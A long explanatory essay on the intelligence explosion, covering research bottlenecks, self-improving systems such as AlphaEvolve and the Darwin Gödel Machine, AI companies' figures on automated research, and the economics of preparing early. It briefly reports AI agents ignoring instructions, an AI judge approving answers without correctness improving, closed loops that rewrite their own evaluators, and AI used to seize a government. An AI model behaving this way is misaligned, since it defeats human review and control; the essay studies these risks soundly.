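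MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress depends on the average across all fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics stalled. They add that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing and designing a few experiments. And if equipment were the bottleneck, there would be a strong incentive to build more of it, at first with human workers and later with robots.

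### Experiments that take time

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence alone cannot solve problems. He argued that no AI could find out how cells age by reading everything scientists have written and thinking about it. That requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because cells live at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times as clever would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but scientists still have to check them against nature.

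*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests speeding up experiments by doing each one faster, getting more out of each, running many at once, and choosing better ones. It also argues that thinking is sometimes what is missing. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. During the Second World War, scientists and engineers developed radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years, perhaps three or four times the normal pace.

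The balloon is a good example of an invention that needed no new evidence, but one example can't establish how common such inventions are. The war is weaker support, since governments also paid for huge laboratories and factories. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last. If a drug trial follows patients for five years, only two such trials can be run in sequence in a decade.

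Still, Kelly disagreed with MacAskill and Moorhouse less than it seems. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could solve protein folding in a few hours and have working nanotechnology within days. He expected AI to speed up discovery and hoped the speedup would be significant. His objection is also much weaker for AI research than for medicine, because most AI experiments are computer programs, and the longest wait is usually the few months it takes to train a large model.

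### Tasks that only people can do

AI research may still need people to choose good problems or judge surprising results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with two kinds of progress: AI can learn to do more of the tasks, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it has already learned. The software loop needs both, because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if AI only learns new ones. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

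In this model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about 370-fold, compared with tenfold under Amdahl's law. The ceiling is higher because extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on the others.

Progress speeds itself up in 49% of the paper's simulations. In 80% of them, efficiency limits the loop more than human tasks do. The loop takes off in 85% of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency improves fastest, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. However, the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power for experiments and training, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu raised.

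People also check what AI produces. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, runs fewer AI agents at once than before because "it's only so much my mind can review". A company can remove this bottleneck, unlike a shortage of chips or electricity, simply by deciding to let AI check the work of other AI. Research then goes faster, but the company's staff know less about what they are building.

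### Weak links in the economy

Computers have become about 100 million times as powerful since the early 1970s, but their users' productivity hasn't grown as much. Charles Jones, who published the growth equation, gives this example in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He attributes the gap to weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. For example, a failed rubber seal led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and it didn't matter how well the other parts worked.

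Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity between tasks, GDP is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If AI became infinitely good at all cognitive work, estimated at a third of GDP, the same elasticity would give a gain of 50%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the paper's preferred value, the gain would be less than 20%, but with 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

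In the past, the larger gains came from using machines for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with ever better machines for the tasks they had already automated.

They then simulated two futures in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In their model, weak links that are eventually automated only delay this explosion.

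The timing depends on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti got their figures for how quickly businesses automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machine productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Both scenarios also start from the pace of past automation, and people who expect an explosion think AI will break with that pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation comes earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

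Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get better very quickly at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other valuable work. GDP might then hardly change while AI research accelerated.

Weak links may also hold back the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only when the vast majority of weak links are gone, but breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

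## How far AI now builds AI

How much these bottlenecks matter depends on how much AI research AI can do itself. The second premise was that AI can design better AI. Engelbart's tools couldn't invent anything, but an AI model now writes most of the code at one of the leading AI companies, and researchers have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves.

### What an AI system can improve

These systems improve different things, and some gains last much longer than others.

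| What improves | Example | How long the gain lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | A model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it | Until the task ends |
| The tools and software around the model | An agent writes itself a better program for editing files | As long as the agent keeps the new software |
| Training | A model writes its own practice problems and learns from them | As long as the trained model is in use |
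| The research process | Agents propose and test new training methods | Potentially through every later model |

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. Improving the output is the least recursive of the four, because the next task starts from the same model. A better research process could speed up all later improvements.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers, combines the first two rows into one category with 393 papers. Another 340 papers are about training, and only 139 are about the research process. The survey puts 318 more in a separate category about the evaluator, which is whatever determines whether a change is an improvement. An evaluator can be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another AI model. Self-improvement often fails without one. Language models mostly can't correct their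 own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying can make their answers worse.

The survey also sorts systems by who checks the changes. In some, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic evaluator guides the process while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and adopts its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers are about the second kind. Closed loops that also change their own evaluators are the rarest, although they come closest to what Good had in mind. AI companies may have gone further without publishing their work.

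### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by making many changes and keeping the ones that work. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and scores it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others for inspiration.
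2. It puts these into a prompt together with their scores.
3. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code. A fast model supplies most of the suggestions, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, often on easy tests first so that bad versions drop out early.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the process repeats.

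People decide what counts as a better solution, and AlphaEvolve searches for one. This limits it to problems where a computer can score the solutions.

Google used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that multiplies large tables of numbers on the chips that train Gemini. The kernel has to cut each multiplication into pieces, and the best size for the pieces depends on the shape of the tables and many details of the chip. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for better ones, timing each candidate on real chips. The researchers used half of the table shapes to guide the search and kept the other half to test the result.

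The new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, so a 1% saving implies that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to find gains in many other parts of the process to make training much faster.

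Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, helped make its own training 1% cheaper. AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, so this is a feedback loop, but a 1% saving does very little for the next version of AlphaEvolve. The engineering time AlphaEvolve saves may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that it cut the work of tuning kernels from several months to days. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks.

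AlphaEvolve has also worked on the chips themselves. In 2025 it removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, though Google's standard design software found the same saving independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips and reported that one of its more surprising circuits had gone into them. This resembles Naam's Intel example, except that software now suggests some of the designs.

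### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program people give it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would improve itself, called the Gödel machine. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody could build a practical version, because people can almost never prove that a change to a complicated AI system will help.

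Language models made a less strict approach possible. Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote short programs for jobs such as mining and crafting, then saved the ones that worked to use again. It made its own tools, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that agents of this kind didn't rewrite the process that made them. Live-SWE-Agent (2025), which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its own tools while fixing a software bug.

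The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having an agent modify its own code. It replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It started with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stayed the same throughout.

Each round begins with an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with high scores and few descendants are most likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, suggests a feature that would help, and adds it to its own code. This produces a new agent, which tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200. Mediocre agents stay in the archive because a later change might build on them.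 Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the original. It had given itself a way to view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files. It had also begun making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best. These improvements helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

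The agent's self-improvement is recursive in the sense that matters here only if the agent has become better at improving agents as well as at fixing bugs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the two go together, because changing the agent's code is a coding task. When they had the original agent make all the changes, the gains slowed much sooner, which suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements.

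In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue that comparisons of this kind aren't enough, because the two versions soon work on different agents. They recommend giving an early improver and a late one the same agent and the same budget, then testing what each produces. This is close to Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving AI. Of the 26 that claimed to have a better improver, only four had compared improvers this way.

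The audit also found that only 22% of studies describing their systems as recursive had repeated the whole process at least once and tested the results. A single successful run could be luck. Evaluators can also fail. In one cited study, a model's own judge approved more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could also improve only so far, because it couldn't change its language model or the rules for choosing which earlier versions to build on. One run took about two weeks. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit its own procedure for making changes, but that still doesn't replace training better models. Models have gone from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in about two years, mostly through the ordinary work of AI companies.

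### Anthropic's figures

AI now does some of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Since more code isn't necessarily better, Anthropic thinks the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

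Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated Claude's share of the code at 90% or more, but this includes scripts and experimental code. Code output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of only suggesting it. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one type of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

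Anthropic also repeats a test with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is strong evidence that Claude got better at optimizing code. But Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how much waste the original code contains, and engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code for large models.

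In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%.

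The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The comparison was also unequal because the agents worked a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. An automatic score let the agents improve the result many times over, but high scores on small models didn't reliably predict what would work on large ones.

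Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude makes good research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work between January and March 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only what had happened before that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

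These were moments when people had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the same is true of Mythos Preview, more than two thirds of research decisions would have to be like the bad ones for the model to beat people on average. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still good evidence of progress, if one Claude model is a fair judge of another.

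By Anthropic's account, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse than they are at choosing research goals. It is improving quickly at coding tasks that leave the method open. On the most open-ended of these, its success rate, as judged by a Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

### OpenAI's figures

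According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, and a researcher can run several agents at once. Before June, the staff used less than one agent-workday for every day of human work.

An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more than an hour of a person's, or nothing if the agent is pursuing a bad idea, so OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents used very little of their output for high-level planning.

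OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents did more of every type of research work than in January, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for help with experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

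Completing a whole project is also much harder than completing a single task. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each task would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time. People can keep a project on track by correcting the agent when it fails, so how often they have to step in matters a lot. OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. If researchers gave agents harder tasks as the agents got better, the rates understate the improvement.

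### Choosing experiments

Both companies still rely on people for much of their research judgment, the ability to choose problems and experiments and know which results to trust. Better judgment would also ease the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who picks experiments well can run fewer.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments and learns from the results, separately from its programming skill. The model under test only describes each experiment. Another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

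The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard, then compared how much chip time a person and a model needed to reach the same score.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, if an expert took 40 hours to reach a score, it would take about 17. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a person.

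The models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a published model of AI progress, the model's estimate of the chance that better judgment alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

However, the scores that models reached by the end of an attempt improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026 with no clear acceleration. New models find a good solution much sooner than old ones did, but their final solutions are improving at about the same rate as before. The faster trend would benefit a company that mostly needs to save chip time, while a company that needs solutions nobody has found yet would care more about the slower one.

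Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Some substantially changed a published method, but none contained a component entirely new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. The tasks may be too short to need such invention, so this is weak evidence about whether AI can do it.

Models still made some mistakes that experts avoided. The experts with the best attempts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a good result was due to luck.

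In most TasteVal tasks, a model gets a score after each submission. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring in four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figure also doesn't measure how a model would compare with people when neither knows the score.

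### Choosing what to find out

Much AI research doesn't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They had six days, web access, chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on running the model. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

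The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the researchers' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much after that.

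The agents sent drafts to other AI systems for review dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended accepting the paper. The reviews identified many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both ignored instructions about the paper's length.

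These results seem to contradict TasteVal, partly because TasteVal tested newer models. Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than Opus 5.5. But TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, so the same model can be compared on both kinds of work.

| | TasteVal | Open-ended study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | A fixed problem with a score to improve | A research question |
| Feedback | A score for each submission | Reviews by other AI systems |
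| Standard | The best of at least two experts with the same limits | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
| Result for Opus 4.8 | 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, within the margin of error | Two clear rejections |

The authors had spent months on their questions, whereas the experts in TasteVal had the same few days as the models. A person with only six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, so their study doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was worse than a person with the same amount of time.

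The agents' mistakes also suggest a further explanation. With a score, an agent can tell that an idea has failed and try another. In the open-ended study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when their evidence was too weak. They usually knew from repeated reviews that the paper wasn't good enough, but they didn't know what to do about it. They stopped exploring after ten hours, so it isn't clear that more time would have helped.

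There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems, so the failures weren't peculiar to Claude or the software around it. The team planned to test newer models and more papers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People find the choice difficult too, and the paper estimates that they agree with one another 77% of the time. The test measures only agreement with experts, and an unpopular proposal sometimes turns out to be the better one.

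### How much faster AI progress has become

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learns to choose problems well. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas such as the transformer are years apart. If people choose the directions and AI does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work. The open-ended study gives reason to doubt that this would work equally well everywhere, because an agent that can't tell when an approach has failed needs a person to keep checking, and that person's time is limited. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

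The companies' figures count code, running time, spending and completed tasks, but don't directly measure how much faster AI itself is improving. These counts can all rise quickly while the slowest part of the work hardly changes. OpenAI says it doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its own figures. In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, such a gain would increase overall research effort by only 59%.

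The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to Anthropic. But companies also bought many more chips during this period, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI's help with research. The choice of measure also matters. In TasteVal, efficiency accelerated sharply, but final scores from the same attempts did not.

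To test for a strong loop, a company would have to measure how much more its researchers achieve with each new model than with the one before. It could do this by keeping some randomly chosen teams on the old model for a few months and comparing their results with those of teams using the new one. The teams on the old model would probably fall behind, which is a serious drawback for a company racing its competitors.

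## Why prepare before knowing whether it will happen

An experiment like that would measure the loop as it is now, and a loop that is weak this year could be strong two years later. Governments and companies therefore have to decide whether to prepare while premises 2 to 4 are still in doubt. Their decision depends on the last two premises: that an explosion would be fast and hard to reverse, and that some useful measures take so long to work that they have to start beforehand.

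MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their paper for Forethought, illustrate the speed by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a deadline of 24 hours would have led to a much riskier decision. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

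This half of premise 5 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress in a decade without one. The other half is true only of some outcomes. A parliament can repeal a bad rule about AI in schools. But a group that used AI to seize a government could rely on AI systems that would never turn against it, whereas past rulers always depended on people who might.

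### Nielsen's calculation

In 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out what probability a reasonable person could give to a singularity. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he divided Vinge's forecast into three events:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
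- C: this changes the world so much that the human era ends.

In this account, C can't happen without B, or B without A, so the probabilities multiply:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen then chose the lowest and highest values he thought a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for people with moderate views.

| | Extreme sceptic | Moderate sceptic | Moderate enthusiast | Extreme enthusiast |
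| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B given A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C given B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Singularity | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |

He set these limits because nobody understood intelligence well enough to be surer. Giving human-level AI only a 1% chance would require a deep insight into how thought works, and giving it 99% would require ruling out both unknown obstacles and a collapse of civilization. People are also usually too confident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

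The first commenter on the post complained that Nielsen had guaranteed the result by putting every probability between about 1/5 and 4/5. Another thought that the real range might be 0.0001% to 99%. A third asked whether the same method would give a respectable probability to a teacup in space. Nielsen answered that we know enough to rule some things out. Very few spacecraft could have carried a teapot into orbit around Saturn, and engineers control the weight of those spacecraft so tightly that they would have noticed it, whereas nobody knows anything comparable about minds.

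The most persistent critic split the forecast into eight steps. For example, somebody has to invent the software, build powerful enough hardware, or, with access to both, be willing and allowed to combine them. If a sceptic gives each step a probability of 0.1, the forecast has a one in 100 million chance of coming true. Nielsen replied that the probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. He didn't believe any reasonable person could argue, as the critic's numbers implied, that if someone designed a working AI, there was a 99% chance that nobody would ever get it running properly.

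The critic answered that Nielsen's own three steps had the same problem. The objection is fair, because if every step has the same minimum, the lowest possible overall probability depends on how many steps there are. Nielsen's consistency check is a better test than his minimum values, and it would need to be applied to his three steps too. So we can't use the calculation to estimate how likely a singularity is, but it does show how much someone has to believe to dismiss the idea. Anyone who puts the chance far below 0.2% should be able to say which step will fail and how they know.

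Nielsen's formula may also give too low an estimate, because it counts only the route through self-improvement. Another commenter pointed out, and Nielsen agreed, that software as intelligent as a person could transform the world without improving itself, since people could copy it and run it faster. Nielsen's minimum for A is also out of date. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9, while keeping the extreme sceptic's other numbers, raises the overall probability from 0.2% to 1.8%.

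### What a small chance is worth

Preparation pays, on average, if it costs less than the harm it prevents:

cost < chance of the event × share of the loss prevented × loss

If the event has a 1% chance of happening and preparation would cut the loss by 5%, preparing saves an average of 0.05% of the loss, so the loss must be more than 2,000 times the cost to justify it. Spending a billion dollars would make sense only if the event would otherwise cause a loss of more than two trillion dollars, roughly a fifteenth of what the American economy produces in a year.

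| Chance of the event | Loss needed, as a multiple of the cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 200,000 |
| 0.2% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 |
| 24% | about 80 |
| 50% | 40 |

The chance used here has to be the chance of harm, since a singularity might turn out well. One of Nielsen's commenters gave a 1% to 50% chance that a singularity would wipe out most life on Earth. Combined with Nielsen's moderate range, that gives a chance of such a disaster between 0.01% and 25%, which covers nearly the whole table.

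In 1970, Good argued that even a small chance of enormous repercussions deserves attention. His argument is this calculation without the numbers, but it leaves out how much preparation would help. People have spent far less effort estimating that than estimating when AI will arrive. The 5% is only an example, and if the true figure is zero, no loss is big enough to justify preparing.

### When waiting is better

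Even if preparation is worthwhile, it may be better to wait for clear evidence before starting. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate and bring into force. If clear evidence of an intelligence explosion would arrive eight years beforehand, governments can wait for it and avoid unnecessary negotiations if it never comes. If the evidence would arrive only two years beforehand, a treaty started then would be three years late. Waiting is better unless the warning is shorter than the measure's lead time, which is the time between deciding on the measure and its taking effect.

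Nobody knows how long the warning will be. Suppose again that the event has a 1% chance and a measure would cut the loss by 5%. If the loss is 10,000 times the measure's cost, acting now prevents an average loss of five times the cost, for a net gain of four times the cost. Someone who waits pays only in the 1% of cases where the event is coming, so the average net gain is 4.99 times the cost if the warning is long enough, and nothing if it isn't. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a long enough warning is above about 80%.

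| Loss, as a multiple of the cost | Net gain from acting now | Waiting is better if the chance of enough warning is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 0.25 times the cost | 20% |
| 10,000 | 4 times the cost | 80% |
| 100,000 | 49 times the cost | 98% |

If a precaution is barely worth taking, it is better to wait for a warning, even an unreliable one. But waiting saves very little, and could lose a lot, when the precaution takes little effort or money compared with the loss it could prevent.

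The table assumes that there are no false alarms, that late measures work as well as early ones, and that people recognize the warning and act on it. The last assumption is doubtful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* compares the arrival of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami, with most people on the beach carrying on as before.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before the events begin, and by then only the bluntest responses will be possible. He also warns politicians against picking whichever credible forecast suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town beside it can't carry on as usual just because it probably won't erupt.

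### Whether experts would give enough warning

Waiting until most experts agree that a singularity is close could leave too little time to prepare, because experts have recently underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

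Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

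Other forecasts came much closer, and a few overestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly good. Progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to 75%.

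| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 (survey scored by Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 (same survey) | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

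Todd thinks he went wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when a change may be temporary, but if progress keeps accelerating, people who forecast this way will keep underestimating it.

A consensus can also change too quickly to be useful. Ord notes that within five years, the average forecast for human-level AI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. Anyone who began a 20-year project at the start of that period, thinking there was plenty of time, would now expect to finish it about ten years too late.

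Forecasts changed even faster in November 2026. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by then below 4%. They now expect that in 2027 AI systems will become so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. If they are right, governments that waited for their warning have at most about fourteen months to prepare. But METR's range is wide, and the next estimate could reverse the change in the forecast.

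Most experts expect a much slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the panel that Murphy and colleagues used. It asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

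The experts' median date was 2050, but they also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 if it happened this century. Combined with the 80% chance that it happens this century, that makes roughly a 20% chance by 2039, the same as for Ord's volcano. AI of this kind might not lead to an intelligence explosion, and an explosion might do no harm. But if one case in twenty ended in disaster, the chance of disaster would still be 1%.

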